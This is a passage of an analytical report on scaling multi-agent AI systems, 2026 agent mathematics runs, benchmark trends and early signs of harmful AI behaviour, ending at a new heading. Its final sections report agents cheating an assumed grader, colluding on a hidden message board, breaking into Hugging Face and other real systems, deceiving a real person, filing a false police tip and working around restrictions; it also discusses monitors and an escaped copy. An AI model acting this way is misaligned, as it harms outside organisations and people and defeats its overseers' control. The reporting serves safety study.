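Whether a team of agents does better than a single agent depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team, keeping the models' weights and tools the same. The tests included 50 tasks in financial analysis and 100 in Plancraft, where an agent plans how to craft objects in the game *Minecraft*. A team with a coordinator did about 80% better than a single agent on the financial tasks, which split easily into parts. On Plancraft, where each step changes what is possible next, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

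The same budget could instead let one agent think for longer. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) analyses this choice using an exponent for how quickly one agent improves with more compute. As a simple case, suppose an agent's typical error is proportional to 1/compute^b. If n agents share the budget equally, each one's error is n^b times as large, but averaging n independent estimates divides the error by √n, so the team does better than the single agent if b is below one half. With 16 agents and b at 0.25, each agent's error doubles and averaging divides it by four, so the team's error is half the single agent's. With b at 0.75, the team's error is twice the single agent's. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the agents share.

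Agents built on the same model tend to make similar choices, so a thousand copies may explore far fewer than a thousand ideas. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that started work on a game at the same moment chose the same name for their branch of the code. When Anthropic told another group to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, even though the agents could talk to each other.

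Anthropic also tested how well agents combine what they know. It divided the facts about a decision among four agents so that the facts they all knew pointed to the wrong choice, while the facts that only one of them knew pointed to the right one. An agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. After discussion, groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. Better models lose less information in discussion, but adding an agent to a group doesn't necessarily give the group everything that agent knows.

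Adding more agents can also create problems. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that in building web applications, the tokens used per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose beyond that as coordination used more of them. Token use doesn't measure the quality of the applications. In Anthropic's game experiment, raising the number of agents from 10 to 80 sharply reduced the share of code changes that two older models merged into the shared program. Newer models merged most of theirs, but the finished games were poor with every model and team structure Anthropic used.

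Teams are much better suited to finding security flaws, because different agents can search different parts of the code. Anthropic gave 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview a shared forum and 15 open-source projects to examine. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents, each assigned to one part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million, or about a third as many per token. But half of the flaws the team found were outside the areas assigned to the independent agents, and within those areas the two methods did about equally well. The choice of model made a larger difference, as a team running Claude Opus 4.8 in the same set-up found 41 flaws.

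There have also been successes in coding. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler in nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000. The compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions for a processor, could compile the Linux operating system. Much other work, such as customer service, depends on what the customer says along the way. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) argues that anyone who proposes a team of agents for such work should have to show that it helps.

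### The large mathematics runs of 2026

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic ran agents on some of the hardest problems in mathematics. These runs are the closest real examples of a company using all its machines to work on a hard problem.

| Result | Agents | Running time | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved bound on the zeros of the zeta function | About 60 | A day and a half | 31 million, including a failed first session |
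| Fermat's Last Theorem, first computer-checked proof | Dozens | 11 days | About 6 billion |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, second computer-checked proof | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | About 2 billion |
| Euler equations | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours | Not published |
| Navier–Stokes equations | About 10,000 | 88 hours | About 130 billion |
| Riemann hypothesis | Not published | Not published | Not published |

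The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the open question was whether they could ever produce infinite speeds from a smooth start. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company began its attempt on September 1, after hearing a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. It also had a new internal model, much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, that had been in training since August 28. It set agents to work on every open prize problem and some others. For Navier–Stokes, it told some groups to look for a proof that infinite speeds can't arise and others to look for a proof that they can.

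A group of nearly 100 agents first settled a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. It later used its coding tool Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. It also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the run. The agents proved that a fluid under a smooth outside force can speed up without limit in a finite time.

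The model and the number of agents both changed, and OpenAI published no run that separates their effects, such as the new model with 100 agents on the same problem or GPT-6 Astra with 10,000. The Euler result suggests that the model mattered a lot, because it took only about 5,000 agent-hours, whereas 10,000 agents running for 88 hours would use 880,000. Scale alone was also not enough to solve the other prize problems. OpenAI used about 170 billion tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes and announced no further prize solution from them, although it had cut those efforts short.

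People also supplied important ideas. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the method to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had already combined an infinite series of layers to build solutions that blow up, but the force their construction needed was not smooth. The agents had to close that gap, which was famous and difficult.

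OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computation's cost at several million dollars. That is plausible, since 130 billion tokens would cost $5.2 million at Anthropic's price of $40 per million for Claude Fable 5.2.

Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, and Anthropic's agents translated a simplified version of the proof into Lean. Although they were checking known mathematics, they still had to prove 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic reports that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded once the company moved them to Prove2Me, an ordinary software platform that records which statements depend on which and shows what is ready to prove next.

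*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run with 1,000 agents, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. It finished about nine times as fast as the first, used a third of the tokens and produced a proof one-seventh as long. But these agents ran on a newer model and received 47 proved lemmas (smaller results used in the main proof) from the first run, along with a list of 60 statements to prove. The larger team probably explains much of the speedup, but it is unlikely to explain the lower token use, since larger teams usually use more tokens.

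At public prices, the second run's output would also have cost less, about $80,000 compared with about $300,000 for the first. The first run's model was roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, which cost $50 per million output tokens according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

Adding agents also took engineering work. More than half of Anthropic's runs with 100 agents on a single shared machine had to stop or restart because it ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. The 1,000 agents each had their own virtual machine and shared their work through a database.

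The Riemann hypothesis says that the important zeros of a certain function, which determine how the prime numbers are spread out, all lie on one line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an early attempt to prove it. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to try. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, adding little more than encouragement. This time Claude coordinated about 60 subagents, and they raised the known minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

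Only two of the 60 sessions developed the main ideas. Another 13 contributed ideas, 30 tried to find new ideas and failed, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped to write the paper. The whole effort used 31 million tokens, which would cost about $1,550 at $50 per million. Someone who tested the model with only the first session would have recorded a complete failure.

The full proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November, from the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge working with Claude. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) had already reported an AI proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis on October 19. According to Alpöge's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he was combining two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to the right place to apply them. From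 there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The proof was therefore a joint achievement, with the human contribution coming early and the model's growing over time. How much came from scale is unknown. Grey Enlightenment complains in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) that Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing power was used. The computer-checked version alone was probably expensive. It has 17 million lines of Lean, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). At the first Fermat run's rate of about 460 tokens a line, writing it would take nearly 8 billion tokens, or about $400,000 at $50 per million tokens. This is only a rough estimate, because the Fermat rate includes planning and failed attempts as well as the finished code.

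### How far real parallel scaling resembles Sable's

Mouxiang Chen and colleagues published a real "parallel scaling law" in 2025, after training language models to process each input in up to eight slightly different ways at once and combine the results before choosing each token. This method resembles brains with shared memories more than a team of agents does, because the parallel streams combine numbers instead of exchanging messages. However, developers have to train a model to work this way, and the benefit grew only with the logarithm of the number of streams. If the same formula held for 200,000 streams, the number of processors in the Sable story, the benefit would be only about six times that of eight streams.

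The large runs of 2026 relied on messages, files and databases. During the Navier–Stokes work, agents sent one message for every 48,000 tokens they wrote. If 10,000 agents ran for the whole 88 hours, each sent about three messages an hour. The agents still did a substantial amount of reasoning, writing about a ninth as many tokens as the number of vectors Sable produces in its night.

Alexander's complaint that parallel scaling was an unfamiliar invention is therefore weaker now. Ordinary teams of agents, without the kind of shared memory Sable has, have solved problems as famous as the ones in the story. But the models in these accounts did not change their way of thinking overnight as Sable did, and their weights changed only when a company installed a new version.

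Agents that work through text and commands also leave a record that monitors can inspect. In the second Fermat run, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards. People couldn't do this job themselves, since someone reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would need more than 3,000 working years to read what the Navier–Stokes agents wrote. Supervision at this scale depends on other AIs, and on the agents writing a fair account of what they are doing.

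### Whether inference can carry a model past its tests

More computing at inference can produce a sudden jump in capability if the tests use much less computation than the model later gets. Suppose that testers spend $1,000 on a task, that the company later spends $5 million on it, and that each tenfold increase in spending adds ten percentage points to the chance of success. The company's budget is 5,000 times as large, so the chance rises by about 37 points without any further training. A model that succeeded 20% of the time in testing would then succeed about 57% of the time.

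Getting another 37 points would take another 5,000-fold increase in spending, to $25 billion. Extra inference can therefore produce a large gain once, but the company can't repeat it without far more hardware or a more efficient model. Better models can achieve the same result on smaller budgets, as the falling cost of the Fermat proof suggests.

The company can anticipate such a gain by scaling up in stages and testing the system at each one, as Galvanic could have done with Sable. It would have to repeat those tests whenever it changed the software around the model. For example, a trend measured before the Fermat agents had Prove2Me would have suggested that adding agents was useless.

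A copy that escaped to a few rented computers would lose any ability that needs 10,000 copies, just as Sable's first unmonitored copy should have become weaker. It could still take what the large run had discovered, such as a list of security flaws, and use it with very little computing.

People disagree about how general these gains are. Yudkowsky wrote after the Riemann proof that its methods should generalise to making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", which he says includes making better AI. Williams raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The experiments with fixed models fit a narrower version of Yudkowsky's claim. Teams did well at proofs, compilers and security flaws, where they could split the work and test the results. They did badly at designing an enjoyable game, which nobody can check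 automatically, and at tasks where each step depends on the last.

That still covers hacking and many parts of AI research, but not persuading people. A company can also train its next model on the proofs and programs that a large inference run has found and checked. The new model can then do, with much less computing, some of what the old one could do only with thousands of copies.

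## How smoothly frontier systems have improved

Experiments on small models and the large inference runs of 2026 show several ways AI could improve suddenly. Test results from released models show whether whole frontier systems have done so. Two measures cover enough years to reveal a jump: METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI.

### METR's time horizon

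METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs a model six times on each task, then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

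A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Models usually finish several times faster, so it doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours. It also doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

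The figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), except the last, which Cotra reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 to 3 h 21 |
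| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 | 1 h 57 to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 | 2 h 50 to 12 h 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The horizon doubled every 196 days when measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. By May 2026 the best models were too capable for the test, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, therefore added tasks that take people much longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on the updated measure, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, finishes tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The rise from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra took seven months,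 or one doubling every four months, so there is no sign of a leap between them, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

Measured time horizons depend a good deal on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and the original GPT-4's fell by 35%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, though no model had changed. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for errors in the human times. A systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The measure is therefore better at detecting a lasting acceleration than a jump by one model.

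### Epoch AI's index

A single benchmark is useful only until models solve nearly all of it. Epoch's index combines many benchmarks of different difficulty, so it can follow progress for longer. Indexes of this kind use a formula much like the one for chess ratings. In a mathematics index that Epoch AI built on a similar scale,

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the results at once, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale has no natural zero, so a score of 160 doesn't mean twice the ability of a score of 80.

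Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly tied at the top of the index. Such close races have become normal. GPT-4 led for about a year, but The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that a typical leader lasted about seven weeks. New leaders now arrive sooner but improve less on the previous one. This is some evidence against one company suddenly leaving all the others behind, at least with the models it releases.

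### The break in 2024

Progress on both measures sped up in 2024. The best score on the index had been rising by about 8 points a year, and Epoch AI finds that it rose by about 15 points a year from April onwards. METR's time horizon began to grow about 40% faster in October.

People can always find a bend in a noisy line if they look for one afterwards. To guard against this, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. It scored each curve mainly on how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. On three of four measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well,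 so the exact shape remains uncertain.

The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers haven't aimed their training at conditions like these. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect.

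The jump at the start of the reasoning line was modest. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 in September 2024, and the full o1 scored 143 in December. At the old pace of 8 points a year, that gain would have taken nine months instead of three, so people had about six fewer months to study intermediate models.

Reasoning models may not explain the whole break, because the index sped up in April, five months before the first of them came out. Part of the acceleration METR found may also come from how it measures difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally easy for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models crossed the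 easier range in the period from GPT-4 to Claude Sonnet 3.7, when the horizon's growth seemed to speed up.

Ryan Greenblatt had thought that a big increase in reinforcement learning might raise the time horizon to eight hours by August 2025. Companies made that increase, and several also trained models with far more compute than GPT-4, but GPT-5's horizon was less than four hours. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reports that progress was somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps.

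### Whether 2026 brought another break

The best candidate for a jump in 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April but did not release to the public. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated from the model's other scores that it could do six-hour tasks 80% of the time, which would be six months of progress in two months. It would do tasks of around 40 hours half the time, but the longest task in METR's test was then 30 hours.

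In Anthropic's own version of the index, the estimated speedup depends heavily on where the faster trend begins. Progress became 1.9 times as fast if the trend begins with Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it begins with Opus 4.6. There are so few models after the break that one strong result almost determines the slope. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend.

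METR later examined Anthropic's unreleased models as well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's published case for a roughly twofold speed-up relies mainly on the models' scores, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

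These data could show a single jump, a steeper slope, or both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could be read as showing one step at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but thinks the internal models rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that it fits a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. The jump and the steeper slope would both be important, but neither comes close to taking AI from today's level to superintelligence in one step.

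The pace of improvement across released models as a whole has changed much less. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on Epoch's index in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in early September 2026. The gain of 12 points in nine and a half months works out to 15 points a year, the same pace as since April 2024. Given the margin of error on Gemini's score alone, the true rate could be anywhere from 10 to 18 points a year, but even 18 is far short of a doubling of the pace.

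### Why single tests seem to show jumps

Progress looks much more dramatic on individual benchmarks. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while frontier models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

The same model scored 100% when it used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. This change in the software around the model raised its score by almost 30 points, so comparing the March score with the 100% would partly measure the software change.

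Scores rose in the same way on FrontierMath's Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, solving the one problem that no AI had solved before.

A steady rise in ability can produce a curve like this. Suppose the odds of solving a problem grew by the same factor every month. For the score to rise from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, the odds would have to grow about 1.6-fold a month. The score would be 18% after three months, 48% after six, 79% after nine and 94% after twelve. Most of the increase would come between months three and nine, even though the odds grew at the same rate throughout.

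Benchmark designers also choose which part of AI progress people see. They fill a new benchmark with problems that current models fail, and they stop using it once models solve nearly all of them. Scores on a series of such benchmarks would look like a series of sudden breakthroughs even if AI improved by the same amount every day.

### What the leading models still do badly

Models that score high on tests with clear answers can still do poorly on other work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Epoch's staff graded the results by hand, and no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two are nearly level on Epoch's index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the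 models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

METR's November update included some open-ended tasks too. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

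The best models still get some easy questions wrong. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google collected 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that some model had got wrong. The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of a question. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

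This kind of unreliability matters for takeover because a long plan can fail at any step, but it may not last. An 86% score on an exam designed to target weak points leaves little room for improvement, and developers now know what to fix.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the familiar trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam compares them with data OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's use of AI. For the same models and an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's ratios for September imply internal figures of roughly 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Naam also reports that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

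The comparison isn't entirely fair, because it sets an extrapolation against a measurement on a different kind of work, and some of the tasks people gave to AI may have been impossible. But the gap is too large to ignore. If real work depends on judgement, context and other people, even a sudden gain on benchmarks might affect the rest of the economy slowly. This dependence would offer less protection in computer security, where much of the work resembles METR's tasks.

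### When coding agents became useful

Programmers had used AI for years to write short pieces of code, but around the end of 2025 many began to give it whole jobs. *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex* (Jozefiak, 2026) describes this as a sudden change that came with Opus 4.6: "Before it I was using AI. After it I was building an agent". That is one user's experience, but it fits the steep rise in AI's share of Anthropic's code.

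METR's measure shows no matching jump. The time horizon grew by half between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November, slightly slower than the trend.

Simple arithmetic explains how both can be true. Suppose a job takes a programmer four hours, and that explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes two. If the agent fails, the programmer has to do the whole job anyway. With a chance of success p, handing the job over takes an average of

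2 + 4 × (1 − p) hours.

This is less than four hours only if p is above 50%, so using the agent starts to save time when its time horizon passes four hours. In METR's figures, that happened between GPT-5, at 3 hours 34 minutes, and Opus 4.5, at 5 hours 20 minutes. A programmer with many jobs like this would have had little use for an agent in the summer but good reason to use one every day by Christmas.

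In reality jobs vary in length and some are easier to check than others, so the change took months. It still surprised people who could see the time horizon rising on a public graph, because they didn't know in advance which value would make agents worth using. Nobody knows the corresponding value for takeover either, and people can't discover it by trying the system at work.

### Two old forecasts

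Yudkowsky used to draw intelligence as a line with a village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, and chimpanzees and mice far below them. He expected AI to take a long time to reach the village idiot and then pass Einstein almost at once. Collier's objection that AI has spent plenty of time in between is largely right. The smaller versions of GPT-3 couldn't add three-digit numbers in 2020, and AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026. That took six years and many generations of models, most of which people tested, sold and corrected along the way.

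Six years is less than a tenth of the history of AI, so Yudkowsky was right that the human range is narrow compared with the distance machines had already come. But he underestimated how long people would have to examine systems within that range. The drawing has also turned out to be misleading, because AI has no single position on the line. Models that can prove famous theorems still misread pictures that most people would find easy. A defender of the forecast could say that AI hasn't yet reached the village idiot's level in every respect, and that the rapid part is still to come. The record doesn't rule this out, but the forecast would then no longer describe the abilities that have made AI useful so far.

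People who expect gradual progress often say it will also be predictable, but their record of predicting it is mixed. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40 hours. By March, Cotra thought this forecast was much too low. According to figures Faisal reports, the horizon had reached about 40 hours by September.

Forecasts from METR's trend depend on which period is used to calculate the doubling time. Starting from Opus 4.5, the doubling time since 2019 predicts a time horizon of about 14 hours for September 2026, the one since 2023 predicts 24 hours, and the one since 2024 predicts 48. The most recent trend came closest. Greenblatt also underestimated the pace, expecting AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026. These forecasts were off by months rather than decades, so gradualists have been roughly right about the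 shape of progress. But a few months can be a whole generation of models, and both errors were underestimates of the pace, so people have less time than the forecasts implied.

### Models the public can't see

All public measures miss some models, because companies test and use their models before releasing them and don't release all of them. Axios reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. These models had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed that their companies could release the strongest ones safely. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem also ran on a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use.

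Withholding models can make smooth progress look like a jump. Suppose a company's best model gains 15 points a year on Epoch's index, and the company releases nothing for eight months. Its next release would be ten points better than its last, a larger step than the one from o1-mini to o1, but staff who had watched the intermediate versions would see steady progress. Mythos may be partly an example, since METR's internal data points make the period look more like a change of slope than a jump.

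The companies can also give their own models much more computing power. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says they use roughly 10,000 times as much as ordinary users do. An outsider with the same model may therefore have no idea what it can do at that scale.

If only a few hundred employees can study the intermediate models, everyone else faces something close to a jump, even when progress inside the company is gradual. Governments couldn't prepare for a system they hadn't heard of, and anyone using AI for defence would have to rely on weaker public models. Keeping a dangerous model private may still be the right decision, and companies could reduce these problems by reporting internal test results to outsiders.

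### A future change of method

Seven years of fairly smooth progress is better evidence against a sudden jump from existing methods than against one from new methods. Nearly every model on these graphs is a large transformer neural network, and companies have improved them mainly by adding compute, data and better training. The one major change of method in that period, the move to reasoning models, produced a small jump and a lasting acceleration, neither of which anyone could have predicted by extending the trend as it stood in 2023.

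Larger changes might be rare. If there were a 5% chance each year that somebody finds a method that produces a huge jump, the chance of seeing no such jump in seven years would be about 70%, so its absence so far is only weak evidence against a risk of that size. It is much stronger evidence against a risk of 50% a year, because the chance of seeing no jump would then be less than 1%.

The tests might also fail to show how large a jump was. METR's earlier set of tasks couldn't reliably distinguish a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 200-hour horizon, and every set of tasks has a similar ceiling. The kind of brain-like method Byrnes expects might not appear on the graphs until it was already strong, because METR and Epoch mostly test models people have a reason to use.

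## Whether harmful behaviour has appeared before it could succeed

If the takeover argument is right, a system with hidden aims either behaves well until it is strong or acts too early and fails. In 2026, AI companies reported several cases of seriously harmful behaviour by their own models. None was an attempt at takeover, so they don't quite match either prediction. They are still the best evidence so far on whether harmful behaviour appears early.

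### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them ExploitGym, a set of exercises that tests whether a model can find and use security flaws on its own. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a closed environment. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, and those running on the internal model carried out most of the attack.

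The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which Cotra, Greenblatt and Hjalmar Wijk spent six days at OpenAI. They found that some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat and noticed that other agents were running at the same time. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board in five days.

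The agents soon worked out the answers to the exercises. But they believed that an automated grader would also read the record of their work and reject answers they had got in the wrong way. They tried to learn how the grader worked, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, hoping to find clues. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up this check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

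The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. Even so, when it began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help the rest. This weakens the hope that large groups of AIs would find it hard to act together because any member could refuse. However, these agents were copies of only two models, and they sometimes came into conflict. They did not find the general method of cheating they wanted during the period METR studied.

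OpenAI detected the unexpected behaviour itself, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13 and disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later. Virtualization Review's *Now Claude AI goes rogue* (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated the research model, tightened its controls and brought in outside reviewers. OpenAI also began monitoring its agents' reasoning and use of tools more closely.

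Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that in May, OpenAI's researchers gave agents training tasks that should have been impossible, and the agents began leaving notes for one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour, because agents in one run increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings. These signs appeared about two months before the Hugging Face breach, but they did not lead OpenAI to prevent it.

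### Claude on real systems and websites

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. Each happened during a security exercise in which Claude had to retrieve a piece of data from a fictional target. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. Anthropic found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 records of past runs, and came across the fourth in records the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

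Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. An internal research model decided that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but when Anthropic reran parts of the incident, it usually carried on. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real, and got into a security company's database.

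Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, but changed its view after rerunning parts of them with altered evidence. Stronger evidence that the environment was real hardly changed Mythos 5's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to "biased reasoning", a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue.

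The UK's AI Security Institute saw similar behaviour in a test where it had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute, which also tested OpenAI models, said it had never seen such severe unprompted deception of a real person. KRDO reports that the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

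The actions in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, were milder. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a tip, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that Claude's instructions ruled out several actions, such as logging in and making purchases, but not submitting forms.

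The tip was marked as spam, and the police didn't learn of it until Anthropic told them nearly twelve weeks later. In other cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw or got around limits on access to data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The company notified the agencies, began changing its training, and turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

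### The model OpenAI didn't release

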